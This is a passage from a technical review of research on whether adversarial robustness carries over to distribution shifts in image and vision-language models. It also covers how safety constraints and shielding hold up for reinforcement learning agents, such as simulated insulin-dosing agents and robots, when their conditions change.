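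Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, tested whether adversarial robustness itself survives a shift. They attacked 706 models on 23 kinds of shifted data and also used six kinds of attack that were not part of the models' training. For ImageNet models, the share of images classified correctly under attack fell by an average of 27 points on shifted data and 22 points under new attacks. For CIFAR-10 models trained against attacks that limit the change to each pixel, both drops averaged 18 points. The most robust of these models fell from 70.7% to 44.4% on shifted data, and a much weaker one from 43.3% to 25.3%. Li and colleagues conclude that more robust models lose more, which is true in percentage points, although the stronger model kept a larger share of its robustness (63%, compared with 58% for the weaker one).

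For most shifts, a linear fit to robustness on ordinary data explained more than 90% of the variation in robustness on shifted data. Extending the line to a hypothetical ImageNet model that resists every attack on ordinary data gives 43% robustness on shifted data. No existing model is near that point, so the figure is better read as a sign of the limits of current methods than as a forecast. Robustness to small pixel changes was nearly unrelated to robustness against attacks that warp the image slightly.

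### Why a correlation across models is not transfer

Taori and colleagues found two robustness scores that rose together across models, but training for one did not raise the other. Robustness to brightness changes and Gaussian blur correlated better with robustness to natural shifts than most other synthetic measures did. Yet models trained on brightened or blurred images showed no substantial effective robustness to those natural shifts.

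A method can also depart from a trend that other models follow. Li and colleagues found that the method ranked 22nd for robustness on ordinary data lost 46 points of robustness on images with added Gaussian noise, while the average model lost 9. Someone relying on the trend would have expected a smaller loss.

A correlation near zero does not rule out transfer either. Adversarial training might help with one shift and hurt with another, or larger differences in data and model size might hide its benefit.

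### A trade-off in a linear model

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, begin with a case that they can solve exactly. A predictor estimates a number $Y$ from several features. The core features determine $Y$ apart from some noise, and the spurious features are merely correlated with the core ones. Let $\theta^*$ be the true weights, which are zero on every spurious feature, and let $\theta$ be the predictor's weights. If the features have a Gaussian distribution with covariance $\Sigma$ and the noise has variance $\sigma_w^2$, the ordinary squared error is

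$$\sigma_\theta^2=(\theta-\theta^*)^\top\Sigma\,(\theta-\theta^*)+\sigma_w^2$$

An attacker may now change the features by an amount $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$. This can move the prediction by at most $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$, where $1/p+1/q=1$, and the attacker always moves it away from the right answer. An error of size $r$ therefore grows to $r+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$. The average size of a Gaussian error is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sigma_\theta$, so squaring and averaging gives the adversarial loss:

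$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta)=\sigma_\theta^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\;\varepsilon\,\sigma_\theta\|\theta\|_q+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2$$

The first term favours the true weights and the last favours small ones, and the best compromise may put some weight on spurious features.

Take one core and one spurious feature, each with variance 1, a correlation of 0.9 between them and noise of variance 0.01. An $\ell_2$ attack ($p=2$) limits the total length of the change, and an $\ell_\infty$ attack limits the change to each feature separately. With attacks of size 0.5, the true weights and a predictor that divides its weight evenly have these losses:

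| Condition | True weights (1, 0) | Even weights (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| $\ell_2$ attack | 0.340 | 0.323 |
| $\ell_\infty$ attack | 0.340 | 0.505 |
| No attack, correlation gone | 0.01 | 0.51 |

Under an $\ell_2$ attack, the even weights are more robust because the attacker has to divide a fixed budget between the features. Against the true weights, the attacker uses the whole budget on the core feature and moves the prediction by 0.5. Against the even weights, the best attack moves each feature by 0.354, which moves the prediction by only 0.354. But if the correlation later disappears, the even weights' squared error without an attack is 0.51 instead of 0.01.

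Weights of about 0.7 and 0.25 defend better than the even weights. They bring the loss under the $\ell_2$ attack down to 0.264, compared with 0.322 for the best predictor that ignores the spurious feature. Once the correlation disappears, these weights have a squared error of 0.16, so adversarial training still reduces OOD accuracy, though by less than the even weights do.

Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the attacker can move both features by the full 0.5 at once, so dividing the weight between them gives no protection. The true weights then have a much lower loss, and any weight on the spurious feature would always reduce the loss more if it were on the core feature. This changes if the spurious feature's values are three times as large. A weight of $1/6$ then has the same effect as the earlier 0.5, so the same attack has less effect on that feature, and the divided predictor has a loss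 of 0.301, below 0.340.

The theorem concerns the exact average loss, so it describes the goal of adversarial training regardless of sample size. It assumes that core and spurious features are separate parts of the input. This fits a bird and the lake behind it reasonably well but not an object's colour, as Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge.

### Twenty adversarially trained classifiers

Moayeri and colleagues then tested real networks. They took 20 ResNet18 and ResNet50 models that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet, using $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ attacks of five sizes for each norm, and compared them with ordinarily trained networks of the same architecture. Because the architecture and training data match, the comparison is close to a direct test of transfer.

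They used five datasets to test how much the models relied on backgrounds. One of these, ImageNet-9, puts objects from nine broad classes on new backgrounds. One version takes each background from another image of the same class, and a second takes it from an image of a random class, so the fall in accuracy from the first to the second measures reliance on the background. Accuracy fell more for nine of the ten $\ell_2$ models and five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ models than for the ordinary network. For the ResNet50 trained on the largest $\ell_2$ attacks, it fell by 18.9% of its starting value, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet50.

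The Waterbirds dataset contains images of land birds and water birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. The researchers retrained only the last layer of each network on this dataset, so that its other layers stayed robust. All the $\ell_2$ models and 60% of the $\ell_\infty$ models then lost more accuracy than the ordinary network on birds with the wrong background.

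For RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M, they added noise to different regions of each image to see which mattered most to the network. Training on larger $\ell_2$ attacks made models less sensitive to the object relative to its surroundings on both datasets. Training on $\ell_\infty$ attacks had this effect only on RIVAL10. On ObjectNet, adversarially trained models kept a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy than ordinary models did. On ImageNet-C, a set of noisy, blurred and otherwise corrupted ImageNet images, the share was about the same for all models. These corruptions affect the object and the background alike and leave the link between them intact, so the difference between the ObjectNet and ImageNet-C results fits the theory.

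The evidence is strong for $\ell_2$ attacks but much weaker for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, where five or six out of ten is close to chance. The adversarially trained networks are also less accurate overall. The ResNet50 with the 18.9% fall classifies 56.1% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly, compared with 75.8% for its counterpart. Lower accuracy can inflate a percentage fall, but it should not by itself cause a larger fall in percentage points, because a weaker model has less accuracy to lose.

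They also tested the reverse effect, that of a spurious feature on robustness. They tinted CIFAR-10 images so that five classes were usually reddish and the other five usually greenish, then trained networks in the ordinary way. The more reliably the tint indicated the class, the more images the networks classified correctly under attack, as long as the test images had the same tints. The tint changed one colour channel by a quarter of its range, so a small attack probably could not remove it. A spurious feature can therefore make a classifier more robust to attack while leaving it dependent on a relationship that may not hold elsewhere.

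### Adversarial training and unseen domains

Adversarial training has worked better when the aim is to resist attacks in a new domain. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained ResNet50 models on several domains and attacked them in a domain held out of training. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, adversarially trained models correctly classified 76.0% of attacked images in the training styles and 56.7% in the held-out style. Models with ordinary training correctly classified less than 1% of attacked images in the held-out style.

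Robustness also carried over to new domains in medical images. On Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from different hospitals, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack in an unseen hospital from 0.1% to 61.0%, while accuracy on unaltered images there fell only from 93.6% to 91.4%. But on TerraIncognita, a dataset of images of wild animals at different locations, accuracy under attack was 52.9% in the training locations and only 4.0% in a new one. Visual similarity between domains did not predict how well robustness would carry over.

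Robustness, which the method targets, carried over to the new domain in these experiments, but accuracy on unaltered images from that domain fell from 80.2% to 75.3% on PACS and from 44.1% to 27.5% on TerraIncognita. A stronger form of adversarial training lowered it further on both. Alhamoud and colleagues contrast this with earlier work in which adversarially trained networks did better than ordinary ones on new tasks. In that work, developers could fine-tune the network on data from the new task, whereas here no data from the new domain was available before the test. Adversarial training may therefore produce features that are useful for new tasks but a classifier that does not use them well without fine-tuning.

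### Using domain-generalization methods against attacks

A model can generalize well out of distribution and still have almost no adversarial robustness. Li and colleagues tested two leading methods for classifying corrupted images. One of them, CARD-Deck, correctly classified 96.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 83.5% of shifted ones, but only 1.0% under attack. A smaller network with standard adversarial training scored 83.4%, 64.6% and 49.4% on the same three measures. Each model did much better than the other on the property it was built for. Their different architectures are unlikely to explain a 48-point gap under attack.

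A more promising approach is to keep adversarial training and treat different kinds of attack as different domains. Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, did this with Risk Extrapolation (REx), a method that penalizes differences in loss between training domains. If $L_a(\theta)$ is the average loss under attack $a$, the network minimizes

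$$\frac1k\sum_{a=1}^{k}L_a(\theta)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_a\big[L_a(\theta)\big]$$

where $k$ is the number of training attacks and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one network has losses of 0.2 and 1.0 under two attacks and another has 0.7 under both. The first has the lower average, 0.6 compared with 0.7, but its variance is 0.16, so the second is better whenever $\beta$ is above 0.625. The penalty reflects the idea that a network which is equally good against all known attacks is less likely to have a weakness that an unknown attack can exploit.

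An image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every attack in a collection. On CIFAR-10, the best earlier method reached 16.9% and REx reached 23.5%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the score rose from 3.4% to 25.9%. The paper also reports gains against attacks that appeared only in testing. The networks often did worse against the easiest attacks, as expected from a method that evens out losses.

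When Li and colleagues re-tested one version of this method on CIFAR-10, the advantage disappeared. Its robust accuracy on shifted data was 26.2%, compared with 30.2% for standard adversarial training, and its average robustness to six new attacks was 26.1%, compared with 27.9%. Li and colleagues used different attacks and averaged the scores over them, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues scored each image by its worst case. A method that trades performance on easy attacks for performance on hard ones can have a better worst-case score but a lower average. Even so, the re-test means that the gain is not general.

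Li and colleagues found one sign of transfer. A form of adversarial training meant for unfamiliar attacks also raised robustness on shifted images, from 30.2% with the standard method to 31.4%. But the network's accuracy on ordinary images was about 10 points lower, at 72.9%.

### Which shifts adversarial training helps with

These results look inconsistent mainly because the experiments use different kinds of shift. Adversarial training helps most when the shift resembles an attack. Taori and colleagues tested classifiers on short runs of video frames that look nearly identical to people, and scored each classifier on its worst frame in each run. Adversarially trained models had an effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on another. They were more consistent from frame to frame than ordinary models with the same accuracy, but their accuracy was lower to begin with.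 Among ResNet50 models, adversarial training lowered worst-frame accuracy by an average of 8.5 points on the first dataset and 0.7 on the second.

Adversarial training can also help when images appear in a new style. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, one adversarially trained model exceeded the trend by 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than the model it derived from. This model also had an architecture that suppresses noise, so adversarial training may not account for the whole gain. Work that Alhamoud and colleagues cite found that adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape and less on texture. This may explain the gain, since a painting of a dog keeps the dog's shape.

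The clearest test of this explanation comes from *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which evaluates adversarial training under two kinds of shift, with two datasets for each. In a diversity shift, a feature that does not determine the label takes values that were absent in training, as when a classifier trained on cartoons is tested on sketches. In a correlation shift, the feature's values appeared in training but their relation to the label changes, as with colour in ColoredMNIST.

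They also proposed a new version that makes the attacker use a single perturbation for a whole domain. For small perturbations, standard adversarial training nearly amounts to adding a penalty to the ordinary risk, and the new version changes the penalty:

$$\text{one per image: } \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\big\|\nabla_x\ell(f(x),y)\big\|\qquad\text{one per domain: } \varepsilon\,\big\|\mathbb{E}\,\nabla_x\ell(f(x),y)\big\|$$

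The gradient $\nabla_x\ell$ measures how the loss changes with the image. If brightening a pixel raises the loss on one image and lowers it by the same amount on another, the two effects cancel in the second, domain-wide penalty but not in the first. The domain-wide penalty therefore mainly penalizes sensitivity to features that images in a domain share, such as the grass behind every animal in a set of outdoor photographs.

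This links adversarial training to invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every domain. The practical form of IRM penalizes how sensitive each domain's loss is to rescaling the classifier's output. Xin and colleagues prove that this penalty is the square of a reweighted version of the domain-wide penalty, with weights that come from the image itself. The two penalties match up to a constant only in an extreme case, with one image per domain, a particular perturbation and no constant terms in the network. The result shows that the two training objectives are similar, but it doesn't reduce one problem to the other.

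Their accuracies on unseen domains, in percent, were as follows. ColoredMNIST and NICO (images of objects in different contexts) test correlation shift, and PACS and TerraIncognita test diversity shift.

| Training method | ColoredMNIST | NICO | PACS | TerraIncognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.5 | 72.1 | 81.5 | 42.6 |
| Adversarial, one perturbation per image | 57.9 | 70.5 | 82.0 | 42.6 |
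| Adversarial, one per domain | 68.4 | 72.6 | 82.0 | 42.7 |
| IRM | 70.2 | 73.3 | 81.1 | 42.0 |

Standard adversarial training was slightly worse than ordinary training under correlation shift and no worse under diversity shift, though most of these differences are within the variation between runs. The domain-wide version gained about 10 points on ColoredMNIST, far more than that variation, and little elsewhere. Using one perturbation for all domains together gave only 58.7% on ColoredMNIST, so the gain depends on knowing which domain each image comes from. (Robey and colleagues used a different protocol, so their results on this dataset are not comparable.)

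Accuracy also depends on the size of the attack. Alhamoud and colleagues used a fixed attack size on PACS and lost about 5 points of accuracy, while Xin and colleagues chose the size by validation and lost none. On NICO, raising the size of the domain-wide perturbation well above the best range lowered accuracy from 72.6% to between 64.6% and 67.9%. A small perturbation may do little harm simply because it barely changes the training.

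More recent theory explains why results for $\ell_\infty$ attacks are so mixed. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, study a classifier with one core and one spurious feature. They train it on clean data, use it to perturb the data, train a second classifier on the result, and test the second classifier on data in which the spurious feature is useless. When the spurious feature agrees with the label moderately often in training, $\ell_\infty$ perturbations improve accuracy. When it agrees very often, they improve accuracy if the core feature separates the classes more easily than the spurious one, and reduce accuracy if the spurious feature separates them more easily. Perturbations with an $\ell_2$ limit brought no consistent gain.

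Full adversarial training, which perturbs the data again at every step, gave the same pattern in their experiments. But those experiments used artificial data with two features, because it is hard to measure how separable the features of real photographs are. Developers therefore cannot yet use the theory to predict which case applies to a given dataset.

Training can also use perturbations that are not attacks. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) uses images altered to change a classifier's answer while remaining realistic. On Waterbirds, this raised accuracy in the worst group, water birds on land, by 12% over ordinary training, even though that group has only 56 training images. Models trained on other kinds of perturbation still focused on the background. An attack can change any pixel that affects the classifier, but a realistic change from one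 bird to another has to alter the bird.

### Vision-language models

Much of the current work concerns models that learn from images and text together. The most widely studied is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. CLIP can classify images into categories it was not trained on by comparing each image with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes the usual way to make CLIP robust, which is to adversarially fine-tune it on one dataset, often ImageNet. Researchers then test it by attacking it on datasets it did not see during fine-tuning. An early method that trains on class labels tends to overfit to the fine-tuning data, and a later one avoids this by not using labels or the text part of the model.

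A technique from OOD generalization has also made image classifiers more robust to attacks. Earlier researchers had found that CLIP performs better under distribution shifts if it is fine-tuned with the caption-matching loss from its original training instead of a classification loss. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) applies the same idea to adversarial fine-tuning and reports significantly better robustness across datasets and domain shifts. This is transfer in the report's sense, although the technique only supplements adversarial training. The original loss may help in both cases by preserving general knowledge that narrower fine-tuning erases.

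Success on the fine-tuning dataset still does not reliably predict success on other datasets. *AGFT* (2026) compares its method for adversarially fine-tuning CLIP with another method, TGA-ZSR. TGA-ZSR did better on ImageNet, which both methods used for fine-tuning, but AGFT did better on ImageNet-R and on a set of sketches of ImageNet classes.

Adversarial fine-tuning can make CLIP worse on difficult images that contain no adversarial perturbations. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested 22 vision-language models on several kinds of these images. Some showed objects with misleading words attached, such as a label naming a different object. Others came from ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that an older classifier consistently got wrong. The adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP correctly classified 31.6% of the objects with misleading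 words and 34.2% of the ImageNet-A photographs. Ordinary CLIP did better on both, although the two had comparable accuracy on ImageNet.

Heatmaps of the models' attention suggest a reason. Adversarial fine-tuning spread attention more evenly over the image, but the models still gave too much weight to written words. A printed word is a large, legible change, so training against tiny changes to pixels does not teach a model to ignore it. Jia and colleagues compared families of models instead of matched pairs, so differences in size or architecture may have contributed to the gap.

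SigLIP2, a newer family of models from Google, led on nearly all their classification tests and was the most robust overall. Its advantage may come from more varied training data, which would fit the exception Taori and colleagues found in 2020. But SigLIP2 also differs in its loss and other parts of its training, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of these differences.

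## Experiments on safety constraints when an agent's conditions change

Algorithms for constrained reinforcement learning train an agent to satisfy a safety constraint under one set of dynamics. Experiments on image classifiers cannot show whether the agent will still satisfy it under other dynamics, which is a question of OOD generalization. Experiments on simulated patients and robots suggest that agents become considerably less safe in new conditions. Developers can recover some of the lost safety by checking the agent's actions as it operates, but not by training for robustness alone.

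### Constrained agents with unfamiliar patients

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight constrained learning algorithms on simulated patients with diabetes. Every five minutes the agent could recommend a dose of insulin and a meal. Insulin lowers blood glucose after a delay, so an agent that keeps adding doses while glucose is high can push it dangerously low an hour later. Patients differ in how strongly they respond to insulin and how fast they absorb food, and the agent cannot observe these traits.

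The simulator covered type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes no insulin, and type 2 diabetes with and without an insulin pump. For each of these three cases in each of three age groups, the researchers trained an agent on one patient and tested it on nine others. With seven of the eight algorithms, glucose stayed in the healthy range, 70 to 180 mg/dL, for 83% to 89% of the time in the training patients and 74% to 78% in the unseen ones. The drop was 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points, or two to three hours a day. The researchers' examples of safety requirements are 80% of time in range and a score below 5 on an index of clinical risk. All seven algorithms met both requirements on the training patients but neither on the unseen ones.

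The eighth algorithm, PCPO, scored 37% on the training patients and 39% on the other patients. It had never learned the task, so the small gap is not evidence that it generalizes well.

The seven algorithms enforce the limit in different ways. Some apply an adjustable penalty to violations, some correct each update that would break the limit, and one alternates between raising reward and lowering cost. Their losses in safety are nonetheless similar, which suggests a shared cause, that they all enforce the limit only on the training dynamics. However, the formal limit applied to a training cost, while the comparison uses clinical outcomes, so it shows that the agents became less safe but not how often they exceeded the limit.

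### Other explanations for the gap

The longer test episodes probably do not explain the gap in scores between training patients and unfamiliar ones, unless errors build up faster in unfamiliar patients. Training episodes lasted one simulated day and test episodes lasted seven, which gave errors more time to build up in testing. But the scores for the training patients apparently also come from seven-day runs, so the extra time would affect both groups.

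Training on single patients is a more plausible explanation for the gap. An agent trained on one patient has no data on how patients vary. The scenario approach bounds the probability that a design that meets sampled constraints will break a new one. With one sampled constraint, that probability may be 50% even if the design has only one adjustable variable, and these agents have thousands. Kwon, Lamp and Feng chose single patients because real patient data are scarce, and they trained no agent on more than one. Their results therefore cannot show whether training on more patients would shrink the gap, and its size may not be typical of constrained learning.

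The unseen patients might also simply be harder to treat. The comparison cannot test this because it includes no agents trained on those patients. One result counts against this explanation for type 2 patients with pumps. After the researchers added a safety filter to one of the same agents, unseen patients in this group spent 95% of the time in range.

### How shielding works

The filter is called a shield. It sits between the agent and the environment and changes the probabilities of the agent's actions without retraining the agent. In the diabetes simulator it works as follows at each step:

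1. If glucose is below 60 mg/dL, the shield recommends about 15 grams of carbohydrate and blocks insulin.
2. If glucose is between 60 and 80, the shield makes no predictions and leaves the decision to the agent, because small prediction errors in this zone led to repeated, unnecessary meals.
3. If glucose is 80 or higher, the shield takes the insulin doses that the agent considers most promising, pairs each with every meal size, and predicts the patient's glucose for each combination over a fixed period.
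4. The shield penalizes a combination if predicted glucose falls below 80 or rises above a threshold set somewhat under 180. It lets the rest through.

The predictor is a neural network that has learned several patterns of glucose change. For each patient, it finds the mixture of patterns that best fits that patient's recent readings. The shield can therefore adapt to a new patient, while the agent's own network does not change after training.

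A theorem states when this protects the patient. Let $G_\tau(a)$ be the true glucose at time $\tau$ after action $a$, and let $\hat G_\tau(a)$ be the prediction. Suppose that for every action the predictor rarely overestimates glucose by more than $\varepsilon$ at any time in the period:

$$\Pr\Big[\max_\tau\big(\hat G_\tau(a)-G_\tau(a)\big)\le\varepsilon\Big]\ge1-\alpha$$

If the shield lets an action through only when predicted glucose stays at or above $70+\varepsilon$, then

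$$\Pr\Big[\min_\tau G_\tau(a)\ge70\Big]\ge1-\alpha$$

This holds because, whenever the prediction overestimates glucose by at most $\varepsilon$, true glucose is at least the prediction minus $\varepsilon$, which is at least 70. The threshold of 80 corresponds to $\varepsilon=10$.

The theorem accounts for differences between patients only by assuming that the predictor works for each patient. This assumption must hold in each situation, not only on average, because the shield favours actions with high predicted glucose, and overestimates are likely to be common among those predictions.

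The measured errors make the assumption doubtful. On unseen patients, the predictor's average error ranged from 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes who use a pump to 30 mg/dL for children with type 1. The average error exceeded the 10 mg/dL margin in five of the nine groups. Fitting the predictor to the individual patient reduced the error by only 1% to 10%.

The shield the researchers tested is also weaker than the one in the theorem. It subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of a risky action's probability and then rescales the probabilities. Subtracting 5 makes the action about 150 times less likely relative to the others, but it can still happen. The theorem's guarantee also covers only one decision at a time, and a day contains 288 decisions. The evidence for this shield is therefore its performance in the experiments.

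### Gains and failures

The table gives the percentage of time in the healthy range. The last column is an average over the three kinds of diabetes.

| Algorithm | Training patients | Unseen patients | Unseen patients, with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3 | 76.7 | 86.9 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3 | 75.2 | 86.8 |
| CRPO | 84.9 | 74.5 | 85.3 |
| RCPO | 83.0 | 74.1 | 83.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1 | 75.4 | 79.7 |
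| CUP | 89.4 | 77.7 | 79.3 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8 | 74.4 | 79.1 |
| PCPO | 36.7 | 38.8 | 41.3 |

With the shield, four algorithms did about as well on unseen patients as they had on the training patients without it. Three others recovered about half or less of the performance they had lost. Kwon, Lamp and Feng do not separately report shielded results for the training patients, so part of the gain may be a general improvement in control that has little to do with the shift.

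The largest gains, 14.2 points for PPO-Lag and 13.5 for CPO, were in type 2 patients with pumps. The average gain across all eight algorithms was 7.8 points in that group, 4.5 for type 1 patients and 4.4 for type 2 patients without pumps. These results assume that patients follow every recommendation. In a separate test over all patients, PPO-Lag gained 5.6 points with full compliance and 5.0 when patients accepted only half of the recommendations, while CPO gained 3.5 and 3.6.

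Shielding did not help CUP or PCPO in type 1 diabetes, where time in range fell by 0.2 points for CUP and 0.1 points for PCPO. The PCPO result shows a general limit of the method. Because the shield reweights the agent's proposals, it can improve little when those proposals are poor.

In type 2 patients without pumps, RCPO and TRPO-Lag gained less than a point and glucose became more variable. The researchers attribute the variability to emergency meals, which raise glucose suddenly. For TRPO-Lag, the rate of low-glucose events fell from 20.8% to 14.0%, but the rate of high-glucose events rose from 0.7% to 3.6%. The shield thus replaced some of the risk of low glucose with a risk of high glucose, which may be a good trade because low glucose is the more urgent danger.

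The researchers also tried a simpler shield, using fixed rules like those in commercial insulin pumps, which suspend insulin when glucose is low and falling. This shifted much more of the risk from low glucose to high glucose. In type 1 patients treated by CPO, the rules cut low-glucose events from 12.4% to 1.8% but raised high-glucose events from 0.3% to 7.1%. With PPO-Lag, time in range fell from 78.7% to 73.2%. A rule that reacts only to the present state can therefore enforce one limit well and still leave the patient worse off.

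### Guarantees that include the shift

Other methods use different kinds of knowledge about the new conditions to try to justify the assumption that the diabetes shield relies on.

One approach is to collect data on the new dynamics and plan for every possibility consistent with the data. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) sample every action in every state many times and compute an interval for the probability of each outcome. With 95% confidence, the intervals contain all the true probabilities. Their shield then tracks a violation budget, which limits how likely the agent may be to break the safety rule from that point on. The agent may choose an action outright only if the expected violation stays within the budget even in the worst case the intervals allow.

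Suppose the remaining budget is 10%, and an action leads either to a safe state or to a risky one from which even the best policy fails 40% of the time. If the data show that the probability of reaching the risky state is at most 20%, the worst-case failure probability is $0.2\times0.4=8\%$ and the shield allows the action. With less data, the upper limit might be 30%. The worst case is then 12%, so the agent may take the action at most five times in six and must choose a harmless alternative the rest of the time.

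Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield allows is safe for all dynamics within the intervals. If the shield's calculations are exact, the agent can still earn as much reward as the best safe policy. They tested the method on simulated media streaming, a grid world and Pac-Man. Shields built from single best estimates of the probabilities often missed the required safety level with small or moderate numbers of samples. The robust shields met it, but agents earned less reward when data were scarce. With very few samples, the researchers could not build a robust shield.

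Like the scenario bound, this guarantee requires samples from the conditions the agent will face. The researchers drew their samples from a simulator. Without a simulator, a doctor would have to try every dose on a new patient in every state, including the dangerous ones.

A method for hidden parameters needs much less data from the new conditions because it learns from similar ones beforehand. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, studied simulated robots whose gravity, friction, mass, inertia and damping vary between episodes. Their predictor first learns a set of basic motions from 1,000 episodes. During operation, it fits a weighted sum of these motions to the robot's recent movements, much as the diabetes predictor does with glucose.

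Their shield sets its safety margin by conformal prediction, a way of turning past errors into a bound on the next one. With 99 past errors and an allowed failure rate of 2%, the bound is the 98th smallest error. If past and future errors are interchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, the next error stays within the bound with at least 98% probability. A change in the dynamics breaks that condition, so the researchers use a version that keeps adjusting the bound to recent errors. The shield subtracts a margin based on this bound from the predicted distance to danger and picks among the actions that still look safe. If none do, it picks the one that looks least unsafe.

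They prove that if the prediction error stays within the bound with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ at each step, the long-run rate of violations is at most

$$\delta+\bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta)$$

The term $\bar\epsilon$ accounts for steps at which the shield finds no safe action. With $\delta=2\%$, the bound is 2% if a safe action is always available and 6.9% if $\bar\epsilon$ is 5%. But the theorem guarantees only that $\bar\epsilon$ lies between 0 and 1, and at 1 the bound is 100%, which every policy satisfies, so the result is useful only to someone who can show that a safe action is almost always available.

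The physical parameters ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 in training and lay outside that range in testing, which also had more obstacles. The shielded agent, which also had an extra safety term in its training objective, combined high reward with few violations in all four tasks. The researchers compared it with six constrained algorithms that received the true parameters as input. Two kept violations low by giving up reward, and the other four were erratic. All six had trained on varied dynamics, so varied training alone did not make constrained agents reliable outside the range they had seen.

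A third kind of knowledge is an observable sign of the shift. In *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), a simulated car plans a path between two other moving vehicles. It predicts where they will go, draws a region around each prediction and avoids those regions. The regions must contain the vehicles' true positions with a probability of at least 90%, and the right size depends on how the vehicles are moving. The car briefly measures their average sideways speed. A generative model that has learned how prediction errors vary with that speed then produces typical errors, and the car uses them to compute a conformal bound $C$.

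The generated errors may differ from the real ones, so the planner enlarges the bound. In the experiments, the researchers measured this difference by the infinity-Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of errors. If no error has to change by more than $r$ to turn one distribution into the other, a bound of $C+r$ holds for the real errors at least as often as $C$ holds for the generated ones. For example, if generated errors stay within 0.4 metres 90% of the time and $r$ is 0.1 metres, regions with a radius of 0.5 metres are large enough. The car then avoids collisions with a probability of at least 90%, provided the planner can find a path at every step.

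The researchers trained the generative model on five shifted environments and tested the planner on those and five others. With the enlarged regions, the planner reached its 90% target in all ten, and the car almost never collided. Without the enlargement, the regions failed more often, and most of the resulting collisions occurred when the car planned only once at the start. Replanning at every step prevented many collisions even when the regions were too small, so some of the safety in these tests came from feedback.

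Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know $r$ without some prior knowledge. They estimate it from data in the shifted environments, or from the most similar environments when they have no data from the current one. Four of the five new environments lay between two that the model had trained on. The guarantee also depends on the relevant change affecting the sideways speed. If the other drivers started to brake abruptly without swerving, the sideways speed would stay at a familiar value and the car might draw its regions too small.

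All these guarantees treat OOD generalization as part of constraint satisfaction. The first method uses an uncertainty set of transition probabilities, and the other two use uncertainty sets of prediction errors. The diabetes agents were trained on a single patient, so they had no data that could determine such a set.

### Whether training for robustness makes agents safer

Early evidence on adversarial training was discouraging. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) argued from theory and experiments that it makes robot controllers less safe. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, and they found that in robots this loss appears as brief errors, persistent errors and errors that occur only under certain conditions. A small loss of accuracy matters more in a robot than in a photo classifier. If a robot interprets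 ten images a second, one extra error per hundred images means an extra error every ten seconds on average, and any of them may come at a bad moment.

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared robust and standard reinforcement learning algorithms under 273 disturbances of varying kind and severity, including sensor noise, altered physics and delayed actions. In the main comparison of 20 algorithms, the robust ones scored higher on average at every level of severity, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points on a normalized scale under the mildest disturbances to 5.1 points under the most severe. Methods did not reliably do best under the kind of disturbance they were designed for. When several disturbances occurred together, the strongest methods fell below half of their normal score.

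Those scores measure how well an agent does its task, but an agent can do its task well and still be unsafe. Chen and colleagues had a simulated robot arm open a drawer while keeping its joints within safe limits. One agent had trained with domain randomization, which varies the physical parameters between episodes so that the agent learns to handle many conditions. It achieved 99.6% of the top performance score but exceeded the safety cost budget in every episode. An agent trained with a method called SPiDR performed equally well and stayed within the budget in 84% of episodes. SPiDR also randomizes the physics, but it limits the safety cost and increases that cost wherever its models' predictions of what will happen next differ.

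The first agent's training objective contained no cost, so its failure shows that an agent can become very good at a task under varied conditions without learning a limit missing from its training. It does not show that randomization made the agent less safe. This failure also differs from learning the wrong goal from a correct reward. The comparison lacks an agent trained with a cost limit but no protection against changed conditions, so it cannot show how much of SPiDR's advantage comes from the limit and how much from the allowance for uncertainty.

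Task performance was also a poor guide to safety on a humanoid robot. The two policies with the highest task scores survived only about a quarter of the time when their actions took effect late. Among the methods tested on both robots, only those designed for robustness and constraints together did well on task performance and safety on each.

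## Experiments on agents that stay capable but pursue the wrong goal

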